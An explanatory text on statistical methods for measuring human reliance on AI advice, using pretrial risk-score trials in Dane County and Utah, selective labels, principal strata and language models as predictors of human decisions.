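| 95% | 14% | 2% |

People given useless advice thus appear to judge it well, because they seem to accept right advice far more often than wrong advice. A designer might take this as proof that an explanation helps people spot the AI's mistakes.

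### Correcting for a known error rate

If researchers know how often the model errs, they can work back to the true numbers. Let f be the share of right unaided answers that the model predicts as wrong, and m the share of wrong ones that it predicts as right. In any set of N cases with W predicted errors, the number of real unaided errors is about

(W − fN) ÷ (1 − f − m).

If f and m are both 15%, the corrected estimate for the 260 errors predicted in 800 cases is (260 − 120) ÷ 0.70, or 200. The model predicted 90 errors among the 600 cases that the clinician got right after seeing the useless advice. The corrected estimate for those cases is (90 − 90) ÷ 0.70, or zero, so the advice corrected no errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses this kind of correction to estimate what share of speakers at council meetings are members of the public. It takes the classifier's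 error rates from 1,761 examples with known labels.

When the advice works as in the running example, the clinician is right on 680 of the 800 cases, and the model predicted errors on 165 of those 680. The formula gives 90 corrected errors out of 200, which matches the true rate of 45%.

| | Correction rate | Induced-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 45% | 25% |
| Treating predictions as real answers | 63% | 30% |
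| Correcting the counts of switches | 45% | 25% |
| Using only the net change in accuracy | 40% | 21% |
| Range without the assumption below | 40% to 98% | 21% to 42% |

The corrected counts assume that, among cases with the same unaided answer, the model errs equally often whether or not the advice changed the decision. This strong assumption may well be false, because when people are unsure, their choices are both hard to predict and easy to change. Suppose the advice corrects 24 of the 30 unaided errors that the model failed to predict and 66 of the 170 that it predicted. Suppose also that the advice leads people to abandon 10 right answers, all of which the model had predicted would be wrong. The formula then gives a correction rate of 31%, when the true rate is 45%.

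Without the assumption, we can only estimate the range in the last row, which comes from calculating bounds separately for predicted errors and predicted right answers. The predictions hardly narrow the range for corrected errors, but they considerably narrow the range for induced errors, which would otherwise run from 21% to 64%.

The error rates also have to be accurate. If the true rate is 15% and researchers use 12%, useless advice still appears to correct 11% of errors. Estimating m is harder because it requires cases that the person got wrong unaided. A sample of 200 unaided decisions would contain about 50 of these, enough to estimate m only to within 10 percentage points.

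*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same shortage in data on job postings, where a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of the classifier's misses. It also recommends that people who check labels by hand not know the outcome. Likewise, anyone extracting features from old case notes should not see the final decision, or they may notice the features that explain it. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the final confidence interval should include the uncertainty in an error rate estimated from a small sample.

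### Keeping the predicted probabilities

As in the ability-and-difficulty model, replacing probabilities with the most likely answer loses information. In the example, 170 of the 260 predicted errors (65%) are actual errors, as are 30 of the 540 predicted right answers (6%). If the model outputs these probabilities instead of a single answer, the expected number of errors is 170 + 30, or 200, and needs no further correction.

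This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that errors occur in 65% of the cases to which the model gives a 65% chance of error. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that when researchers combine a language model's labels with human labels, keeping the model's full probabilities also makes later estimates more precise. But estimates from probabilities can still be biased. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), which covers estimating disparities when people's race or other protected group is unknown, derives conditions under which estimates from probabilities and from firm labels are each too high or too low.

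Adding up probabilities gives the person's expected unaided accuracy, and hence only the net effect of the advice, not the number of individual switches.

### Language models as stand-ins for a person

A language model can read a description of a case and a record of someone's earlier choices, so researchers don't have to select a few features in advance. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict a person's behaviour in one psychological task from their behaviour in another. They collected data from 601 people on 12 tasks, including gambles, learning problems and games about sharing money.

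The most useful test replaced a person's history with a stranger's. In tasks about risk and delay, the model typically gave people's actual responses a probability of about 41% with no history, 42% with a stranger's history and 45% with the person's own, so it learned only a little about individuals. In tasks about categories and estimation, its predictions were barely better with a person's own history than with a stranger's. In one learning task, the model's predictions varied less between people than their real behaviour did.

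*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error can come from predicting what people in general would say. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built simulated versions of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions, and the simulations were 72% accurate. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations given a full personal record scored barely higher on a measure of accuracy (0.748) than those given only demographic information (0.746). Random answers scored 0.629.

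Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. For the simulations in *Twin-2K-500*, this gives 88%. The adjusted figure is a fair measure of how good a simulation is, but it shouldn't go into the correction formula, because even a perfect score would leave the false switches caused by people contradicting themselves, as in the crossover studies.

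A general-purpose language model may also reason differently from the professional whose choices it is used to predict. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. Researchers who used GPT-4o to predict judges' unaided rulings could therefore mistake the effect of sympathy for the effect of AI advice, such as a risk score.

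In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 11 of 12 models typically gave the same answer each time a case was repeated, while physicians often disagreed with one another. The models' answers varied no more on the cases that divided physicians than on other cases. Asking such a model the same question ten times therefore doesn't give a usable probability that a particular doctor would make a given choice.

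### What the person and the AI saw but the model did not

A model that predicts a radiologist's decisions from hospital records may have only the patient's age, symptoms and history, not the scan the radiologist sees. Without the scan, its predictions are less accurate. They are also biased if the AI has the scan, because the radiologist and the AI will differ from the model's prediction in the same direction.

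Suppose that unaided clinicians are right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the clinicians' overall accuracy is 74%. A model that can't tell the two sets of cases apart assigns every case a 74% chance of a correct unaided answer, which is calibrated overall. Even if the advice changed no decisions, this model would imply that the AI, when right, corrected (80 − 74) ÷ 26, or 23%, of errors and, when wrong, turned (74 − 50) ÷ 74, or 32%, of right answers into wrong ones.

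Researchers can reduce this bias by running the AI on the old cases and giving the prediction model both the AI's recommendation and the right answer as extra features. The person made those decisions without seeing the recommendation, so any association between the two reflects shared information and not influence. The AI must not have been trained on the old cases, since it would be unusually accurate on them.

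### Changes over time

A model of someone's past decisions can become outdated as they gain experience and their cases change. If a clinician's unaided accuracy on the cases the AI gets right has risen from 75% to 80% since the records were collected, useless advice will seem to correct a fifth of their errors on those cases. A hospital may also start sending routine scans elsewhere when it installs the software, leaving the radiologist with a harder mix of scans than the model was built on. Ma and colleagues kept their participants' models fixed, which they consider reasonable for a short session without feedback but not for long-term use.

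Testing the model on randomly chosen old cases won't reveal this problem. It is better to fit the model to earlier years and test it on the last few months before the AI was introduced. Researchers can also withhold the advice on a small random share of current cases. But if using the AI has changed people's skills, those cases show how people decide without it now, not how they would have decided had they never used it. In the earlier example of a software outage, clinicians who had never used the AI were right 74% of the time, while regular users were right 70% of the time without it. A model fitted to the old records could predict the 74% perfectly and still be wrong about the regular users.

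### Testing the whole procedure on unaided decisions

Besides checking predictive accuracy on held-out cases, researchers can run the AI on those cases, keep its advice hidden, and calculate correction and induced-error rates as if people had seen it. Both rates should be zero because nobody saw the advice. Rates of, say, 35% and 7% would mean the procedure is counting prediction errors as reliance. The test should use decisions that played no part in fitting the model or estimating its error rates.

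*From Text to Trust* (2025) made a simpler calculation of this kind. The study used models of people's unaided judgements to help choose which of a language model's comments to show alongside an AI's recommendation. These models were 81% accurate for judgements about income and 84% for judgements about rearrest. The study also compared the answers of a group working alone with the recommendations they hadn't seen. In the rearrest task, people who saw the chosen comments agreed with wrong recommendations less often than the group working alone did. Without that comparison, all their agreement with wrong recommendations might have been mistaken for over-reliance.

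A model that passes the test on unaided cases may still miscount how many individual decisions switched because of advice. Nobody responded to advice in those cases, so the test can't show whether the model errs more often on the decisions that advice is most likely to change.

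## Measuring accuracy when the right answer is seen only for some decisions

Most of the methods so far sort cases by whether the AI was right, so they need the right answer to every case. Bail courts get an answer only for defendants the judge releases before trial, when the court can see whether the police later arrest them for a new crime. If the judge detains a defendant, nobody can learn what would have happened on release. Similarly, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether a lump was cancerous.

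Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases have a known right answer, or label. Counting errors only among the labelled cases can be misleading. Suppose a judge without advice releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the police rearrest 20 of them (25%). With a risk score, the judge releases only 60 of those 80, and the police rearrest 12 (20%). The error rate among released defendants falls, but the judge makes four more mistakes overall. Only 8 of the 20 extra people in jail would have been rearrested, so the score prevented 8 mistaken releases and caused 12 unnecessary detentions.

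Researchers on the Dane County trial have developed two methods for dealing with this problem. Both are designed for trials that randomize whether the judge sees the advice. The second also works without randomization if cases with and without the advice are comparable after accounting for their recorded characteristics. In Dane County, the advice was a risk score with a recommendation. The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail. Some people pay cash bail and go home, so requiring it isn't the same as detaining them. The missing answer is therefore whether someone who was required to post cash bail would have been rearrested if released on a signature bond.

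*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* gives these counts:

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, rearrested | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail, rearrested | 53 | 57 |
| Cash bail, not rearrested | 185 | 186 |

They cover about half of the trial's cases and half of its follow-up period. *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the team's guide to its data, warns that they serve only to illustrate the methods.

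### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

The first approach classifies defendants by what they would do under each decision:

- Safe defendants would not be rearrested under either decision.
- Preventable defendants would be rearrested on a signature bond but not with cash bail.
- Risky defendants would be rearrested under either decision.

These groups are principal strata, which are defined by what would happen in each case under each possible decision. The aim is to find out how the score changes the judge's decisions within each group. A useful score should make cash bail less common for safe defendants and more common for preventable ones. For risky defendants, it is debatable whether the score should make bail more or less common, because bail burdens them without preventing anything.

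The approach assumes, first, that chance determines which cases come with a score, which the trial's design guarantees. Second, it assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. This would be false if the score also led the judge to order monitoring, which the analysis leaves out. Third, it assumes that cash bail never causes a new arrest, which could be false for someone who commits a crime because raising the money left them broke. Finally, as in other trials that randomize cases, it assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others.

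With these assumptions, some of the labels reveal a defendant's group. Anyone who stays out of trouble on a signature bond must be safe, and anyone rearrested despite cash bail must be risky. We can then work out the effect on each group from the counts:

- Safe defendants on signature bonds rose from 52.4% of all cases to 53.1%. Randomization makes the total share of safe defendants the same in both arms, apart from chance. The share of all cases in which a safe defendant had to post cash bail must therefore have fallen by 0.7 points.
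- Risky defendants with cash bail rose from 5.6% of all cases to 6.0%, a change of 0.4 points.
- Total rearrests fell from 28.0% to 27.3%. The bail decision makes no difference to whether safe or risky defendants are rearrested, so the fall must come from preventable defendants. The judge required cash bail from more of them, by 0.7% of all cases.

These figures give the direction of each effect but not its size. To find how much a safe defendant's chance of cash bail changed, we would have to divide 0.7 points by the share of defendants who are safe. We don't know that share because some defendants with cash bail and no new arrest are safe and others are preventable, and the counts don't separate them.

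| Group | Change in cash bail, as a share of all cases | Possible size of the group | Effect within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.7 points | 53% to 72% | −0.9 to −1.3 points |
| Preventable | +0.7 points | 0.7% to 41% | +1.6 to +100 points |
| Risky | +0.4 points | 6% to 27% | +1.4 to +6.5 points |

The range for preventable defendants is nearly useless. They may make up only 0.7% of cases, in which case the judge would have released all of them without the score and required bail from all of them with it. They may also make up 41% of cases, with the score hardly affecting the decisions about them. The directions of the changes are uncertain too, because each change in the second column is smaller than its standard error (2.3, 2.1 and 1.1 points).

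### What it takes to estimate the size

To estimate the group sizes, the researchers also assume that among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave (unconfoundedness). People on signature bonds and people with cash bail are then comparable within each set of characteristics. If 30% of those on signature bonds and 10% of those with cash bail are rearrested, then 70% of defendants with those characteristics are safe, 10% are risky and the remaining 20% are preventable.

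The effect on each group is a weighted average of the changes in the judge's decisions. Suppose half of defendants have short records (85% safe, 10% preventable) and half have long records (50% safe, 35% preventable). The score lowers the use of cash bail by 4 points for short records and raises it by 5 points for long ones. For safe defendants, the average change is (0.85 × −4 + 0.50 × 5) ÷ 1.35, or −0.7 points. For preventable defendants, it is (0.10 × −4 + 0.35 × 5) ÷ 0.45, or +3.0 points.

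This calculation assigns the same effect to safe and preventable defendants who have the same record. If the score, combined with information outside the data, helps the judge tell them apart, the method won't detect this. The judge in Dane County had other information, including a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes details of the defendant's job, family and time in the community. If this information influenced the decision and predicts rearrest, the assumption is false.

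The researchers used a sensitivity analysis to examine how much this could matter. In their model, the judge's severity and the defendant's risk each have a part that the recorded characteristics don't explain, and these two parts can be correlated. A correlation of zero corresponds to unconfoundedness. The estimates changed little at correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, although those for women became much less certain. The analysis doesn't test whether unconfoundedness is true, and it doesn't cover the possibility that the judge's extra information produced a correlation above 0.3.

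The data can sometimes show that at least one assumption is wrong. This would happen if people with cash bail in some group were rearrested more often than similar people on signature bonds, because the estimated share of preventable defendants would then be negative.

### The change in the error rate

The second approach needs neither unconfoundedness nor the assumption that cash bail never causes a new arrest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judge each decision only by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. This gives two kinds of error:

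- A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then rearrested.
- A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond.

False negatives are visible in the records: 22.38% of cases without the score and 21.31% with it, a change of −1.07 points. False positives are not, because they all involve cash bail. But let S be the share of all defendants who would avoid rearrest on a signature bond. Each of them gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, so in each arm

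S = (signature bond, not rearrested) + (false positives).

Randomization makes S the same in both arms, so if one term on the right rises, the other must fall by the same amount. The first term rose by 0.67 points, from 52.39% to 53.06%, so false positives fell by 0.67 points. The error rate therefore changed by −1.07 − 0.67 = −1.74 points.

The judge's error rate depends on S, which is unknown. It could be anywhere from 23.0% to 47.6% without the score, and from 21.3% to 45.9% with it. But S affects both arms equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Whatever the value of S, the error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with the score.

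Researchers can score each case 1 if the defendant gets a signature bond and is rearrested, −1 if the defendant gets one and is not rearrested, and 0 if the judge requires cash bail. The difference between the arms' average scores is the change in the error rate. Its standard error here is 3.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.0 to +5.5 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' characteristics and use a slightly updated version of the data, in which 25% of defendants were rearrested instead of 28%. They also find no significant change and call their estimates "relatively precise". The simple interval, at least, is too wide to support a claim that the score made no difference, because it includes a 5-point improvement, which many courts would value. Detecting a change of 5 points with 80% power would take about 4,100 cases per arm, and detecting one of 1.74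 points would take about 34,000.

### When one error is worse than the other

Adding the two errors together treats an unnecessary demand for bail as exactly as bad as a release that ends in rearrest. Many people would disagree, in both directions. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore give a false negative a cost of 1 and a false positive a cost of c. The total cost changes by

(change in false negatives) + c × (change in false positives).

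The next table shows the result for several values of c, measured in false negatives per 100 cases.

| Cost of a false positive (c) | Change in total cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | −4.8 to +2.7 |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | −6.7 to +3.9 |
| 1 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −13.9 to +9.1 |

Both kinds of error fell slightly in these counts, so the score looks mildly helpful whatever weight, c, is given to a false positive relative to a false negative, but the evidence is weak for every value of c. The choice of c matters more when one kind of error falls and the other rises. If a stricter score cut false negatives by 3 points and raised false positives by 5, it would be worth using only if c were below 0.6. Researchers can report the range of c for which showing the advice appears to help, and leave the choice of c to the court.

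### Whether the algorithm would do better alone

A court may also want to know how the judge compares with the score's own recommendations. No arm of the trial put those recommendations into effect, but the researchers know what the score recommended in every case. Without seeing it, the judge decided as follows:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
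| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the score agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 284 disagreements affect the comparison. The judge gave a signature bond in 195 of these, and the records show whether the judge or the score was right. The judge required cash bail in the other 89, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done without it.

Suppose 65 of the 195 defendants were rearrested. On these 195 cases, the judge made 65 errors and the score would have made 130. If none of the other 89 defendants would have been rearrested, the score would have avoided 89 of the judge's errors. If all of them would have been, it would have made 89 errors that the judge avoided. Overall, the score would make between 24 fewer errors than the judge and 154 more, so the comparison is inconclusive if all errors count equally. But if a false positive counts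 twice as much as a false negative, the score's weighted error total is between 17 and 284 higher than the judge's, so the judge does better whatever the outcomes for those 89 defendants would have been.

Adding data from the arm in which the judge saw the score narrows the range. In that arm, the judge required cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond in only 70 of 948 cases. The two arms contain similar defendants, so researchers can use whichever arm has more of the outcomes they need. If all errors count equally, the range is then at most about 15 percentage points wide, compared with 19 from the first arm alone.

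In the actual data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have required unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly better if a false positive was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The threshold depends on the outcome the court wants to prevent. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), put it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so most cash bail is unnecessary if preventing violence is the only aim.

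The same method can evaluate an algorithm that played no part in the trial, as long as researchers can run it on the old cases. The team gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts behind each risk score and asked it for a decision. It also would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. This result comes from one older model, given one prompt and a dozen facts per defendant, so it is weak evidence of what newer models would do.

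### Judging a decision by more than one outcome

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends only on what a defendant would do on a signature bond. Cash bail for a risky defendant therefore counts as a right decision even when it prevents nothing. In the trial, false negatives fell by 1.07 points, but total rearrests fell by only 0.68. If cash bail never causes a new arrest, the other 0.39 points are risky defendants who got cash bail and were rearrested anyway. If a court counted cash bail for these defendants as an error and a signature bond as correct, the error rate would have fallen by 1.0 points instead of 1.7.

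In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) work out which of these richer standards data can support. A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision is. A standard loss depends on the decision and what happened afterwards, while a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the alternatives. For example, a doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously may regard killing a patient with a treatment as worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one.

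Trial results aren't always enough to calculate that doctor's loss. Suppose that in one population, half the patients would survive with or without the treatment and half would die either way. In another, the treatment would save half the patients and kill the other half. Survival is 50% in both populations, with or without treatment, so we can't tell them apart with a trial. Yet the doctor would object much more to treating the second population.

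Koch and Imai prove that data can be used to tell which of two decision rules has the lower average loss, whatever the population, only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and the outcome under one option, plus possibly a part that doesn't depend on the decision. The doctor's loss isn't additive, because it depends on whether the same patient would have lived without the treatment and died with it.

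When judges choose between only two options, every additive counterfactual loss ranks decision rules in the same order as some standard loss. For example, the error measure for bail penalizes false negatives and false positives. This gives the same ranking as the scores of 1, −1 and 0, which penalize each signature bond that ends in rearrest and reward each one that doesn't.

With three options, a counterfactual loss can distinguish cases that a standard loss can't. Suppose a judge can release a defendant, release them under supervision, or detain them. Detention carries a loss of 0.3, plus 0.2 for each milder option that would also have prevented a crime. The loss from detaining someone is then 0.3 if they would have offended under both milder options and 0.7 if they would have offended under neither. A standard loss treats these cases the same, because both defendants were detained and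 neither committed a crime. The counterfactual loss is still additive, so data can be used to rank decision rules by it.

One objection to losses of this kind is that regret over alternatives may lead to inconsistent choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that minimizing an average counterfactual loss avoids such cycles if preferences cover everything that could have happened, not only what did.

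The theorem Koch and Imai use to answer this limitation assumes unconfounded decisions, an assumption the Dane County analysis was designed to avoid. Randomizing the advice is enough for an additive loss with two options, because a defendant who doesn't get one option must get the other. With three options, if the advice leads the judge to release more people who would stay out of trouble, fewer of them must face supervision or detention, but we can't tell which from the trial. Assuming that a stricter decision never leads to a worse outcome doesn't solve this problem. Koch and Imai show that this assumption makes every counterfactual loss additive for yes-or-no outcomes, but their method still needs unconfounded decisions to compare rules. The assumption is more useful with only two options, where it allowed the analysis above to count bail for risky defendants as an error.

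### Which of these quantities measure reliance

The change in the error rate results from reliance, but like any net change in accuracy, it can't show how many decisions the advice changed. Comparing the judge with the score alone doesn't measure reliance either, because it compares two sets of decisions made separately.

The effects on safe, preventable and risky defendants come closer to measuring reliance, because they describe how the advice changed decisions. But they measure whether the judge moved towards cash bail, not towards the recommendation. If the score led the judge to release some safe defendants and require bail from an equal number of other safe defendants, the effect on safe defendants would be zero even though the judge relied on the score considerably.

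Researchers can estimate reliance without knowing whether anyone was rearrested, because they measure it from recommendations and decisions alone. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge went against the recommendation in 56.7% of cases without seeing it and 48.4% after seeing it. When it recommended a signature bond, the figures were 14.9% and 11.4%. Assuming that seeing a recommendation never turned the judge against it (monotonicity), the judge adopted 15% of the cash-bail recommendations and 23% of the signature-bond recommendations they would otherwise have gone against.

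Separating reliance on right advice from reliance on wrong advice requires labels, which the trial has for one of the two recommendations. When the score recommends cash bail, it can change only the decisions where the judge would have given a signature bond unaided, and the outcomes of signature bonds are on record. The arm without the score has 195 such cases. Suppose again that 65 of these defendants were rearrested and 130 were not. In the arm with the score, the judge gave a signature bond against the recommendation in 162 of 948 cases. Suppose 50 of those defendants were rearrested and 112 were not.

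| Score recommends cash bail | Score hidden | Score shown | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, rearrested (the score was right) | 6.9% of cases | 5.3% of cases | 23% |
| Signature bond, not rearrested (the score was wrong) | 13.8% of cases | 11.8% of cases | 14% |

If the response is monotonic, the correction rate for these recommendations is 23% and the induced-error rate is 14%. Neither figure requires any assumption about how the judge chose whom to release.

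When the AI recommends a signature bond, its advice could change only decisions to demand cash bail, and those decisions have no labels. The trial can still show the net number of errors that the advice corrected or caused, because each additional signature bond comes with an outcome. It can't show how many of the cash bail decisions were wrong or right to begin with, so the rates at which the advice corrected errors and turned right decisions into wrong ones remain unknown unless researchers make further assumptions about the people who had to post bail.

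## Randomized trials with judges who use pretrial risk scores

The Dane County counts in the previous section cover the first year of a longer trial. That trial is one of a series in which the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School randomized whether judges saw a risk score before deciding on bail. The full trial and a larger one in Utah show how much the scores changed real bail decisions and whether defendants then behaved differently.

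### The Public Safety Assessment

Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based formula for scoring people awaiting trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop it from past cases, work they finished in 2013. The formula uses age and eight facts about a defendant's charges and criminal record, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime.

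The formula is the same everywhere, but each court system makes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. These rules, called the Decision Making Framework, depend on local law, resources and values, so defendants with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record they are based on. A trial that withholds the printout therefore measures the effect of all three together.

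### How Dane County ran its trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the PSA for people in jail awaiting their first hearing. They printed the results for the hearing if the case number ended in an even digit; otherwise, nobody in the courtroom saw them. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't see them in advance, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

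The court commissioner, who decided on bail, received the printout, and so did the prosecutor and the public defender. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings of three to seven minutes in which the commissioner often asked the lawyers to argue from the printout or explain why they disagreed with it. The trial measures the printout's effect on the whole hearing, and a commissioner reading it alone might have responded differently.

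The printout could also affect how defendants were supervised after the bail decision. If the commissioner didn't specify a level of supervision, the county's pretrial office used the level recommended on the printout, or its own judgement for defendants without one. If the recommended supervision prevented some offences, that would violate the previous section's assumption that the score affects behaviour only through the bail decision.

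The same assumption requires that hearing about the score doesn't change a defendant's behaviour. Defendants knew they were in the study, according to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019), and they usually heard the commissioner mention the printout at their hearings. This probably had little effect on whether they came back to court. Neither problem affects the comparison of how often the commissioner agreed with the recommendation.

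One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for the risk of missing court and the missed dates behind it. He paid less attention to the recommendation and doubted that it was based on evidence. How often he agreed with the recommendation may therefore understate how much he relied on the printout. If the missed dates led him to require bail when the recommendation was release, he would appear to have overridden the printout even though he had used it.

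### How much agreement the printout caused

The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the commissioner went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. That figure matches the cases in which he hadn't seen the recommendation (284 of 943), so it isn't an override rate. When he had the printout, he went against it in 232 of 948 cases, or 24.5%.

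The commissioner therefore agreed with 69.9% of recommendations without the printout and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. He agreed with 716 of the recommendations he saw. He would have made about 663 of those decisions anyway, and the printout added about 53, or 7% of the 716. If the printout never led him to reject a recommendation he would otherwise have followed, he adopted 19% of the recommendations he would otherwise have gone against. If it sometimes did, it could have led him to follow the recommendation in as many as 260 cases and to reject it in about 210.

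*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the first analysis of these data, found that the printout had little overall effect on decisions. The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each group, about 75% of cases. Agreement still rose because, with the printout, he required bail more often when it recommended bail and less often when it recommended a signature bond. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall totals.

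Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the commissioner had the printout. A comparison of averages would miss this effect too. The first analysis suggested that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Among non-white women, for example, the commissioner required cash bail in 17 of 81 cases without the printout and 6 of 73 with it. These numbers are small, and the researchers compared several groups, so the difference is only weak evidence.

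### The final results

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, analysed all 30 months of the trial. They again found modest changes towards the recommendations, for example among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the printout | With the printout |
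|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Release without cash bail fell by 13 points in this group, while defendants with low scores faced cash bail less often. The first-year average can therefore stay almost the same despite a large change at one high score. Most of the extra bail was $500 or less, which some defendants could pay, so it may not have kept many more people in jail.

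The changes in bail decisions had no detectable effect on what defendants did. With the printout, 28% committed a new offence, compared with 27% without it. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, but the data don't support a claim that strong. If cases kept arriving at the first year's rate, the trial had about 5,600 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of defendants with a new offence would then run from about 1.3 percentage points lower with the printout to 3.3 points higher.

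### Why the outcomes may not have changed

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least one day out of jail, the rate of missing court rose only modestly with the score. Prediction also appears weak in Pierce County, where Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* gives an AUC of 0.61 for the new-crime score. A randomly chosen released person who offended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't 61% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

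However, the comparison in Dane County could make the PSA look worse than it is. The high scorers who got out of jail may have been those the commissioner had other reasons to trust, and supervision may have kept some of them from missing court.

The other explanation is that bail does little to change behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. The first-year counts alone are consistent with anything from 0.7% to 41%, so the estimate must depend on further assumptions about which defendants the commissioner required to post bail. If he chose people who were riskier in ways that the data don't record, bail would look less effective than it is.

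If the 5% figure is right, it is enough to explain the result. At a score of 5, requiring bail from 13 more defendants in every 100 would prevent less than one offence (13 × 5% = 0.65). Bail would prevent more only if the PSA identified the people whom bail deters, but its designers built it to predict who will offend, not who responds to bail.

Hanson may also have learned little from the printout. He said that it covered most of the factors he already considered important, and he could look up criminal records himself. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the interim data for the cases in which showing him the PSA would help most. The best rule, which was to show it only when both scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on, lowered the error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. Hanson believed that the PSA improved his decisions, and told the researchers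 he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes.

### The Utah trial

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse 9,855 first arrests from a trial in four Utah counties: Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber. The researchers randomized defendants instead of cases, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal records they chose to look up and, for about half of the defendants, the PSA.

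The next table compares the two trials, using the shares and counts that the researchers published.

| | Dane County, first year | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the PSA | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with the PSA | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Rise in agreement | 5.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Released without cash bail, PSA hidden | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Released without cash bail, PSA shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |

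Seeing the PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by about 6 points for both the commissioner in Dane County and the judges in Utah. Agreement was lower in Utah because the judges there were much stricter than the recommendations, so the assisted decisions alone would make it seem that the commissioner relied on the PSA far more than they did.

Almost all of the change in Utah was towards leniency. When the recommendation was release, judges released 28% of defendants when they had the PSA and 20% when they did not. When the recommendation was not to release, seeing it made no clear difference. So release without cash bail rose by 5 percentage points overall, whereas in Dane County it hardly changed. The share of defendants with a new offence within two years rose from about 16% to 17%, which could be due to chance.

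By the error measure from the previous section, showing judges the PSA in Utah reduced unnecessary cash bail by 4.5 percentage points as a share of all cases. Releases that ended in a new offence rose by 0.8 points, and total errors fell by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.9 to 5.3). The PSA therefore helped by this measure, unless a release that ends in a new offence is more than about five times as bad as unnecessary bail.

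But this doesn't show that judges became better at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. About 16% of the additional releases ended in a new offence, which is close to the rate for all defendants. If bail doesn't affect offending, releasing the same number of extra people at random would have had much the same result.

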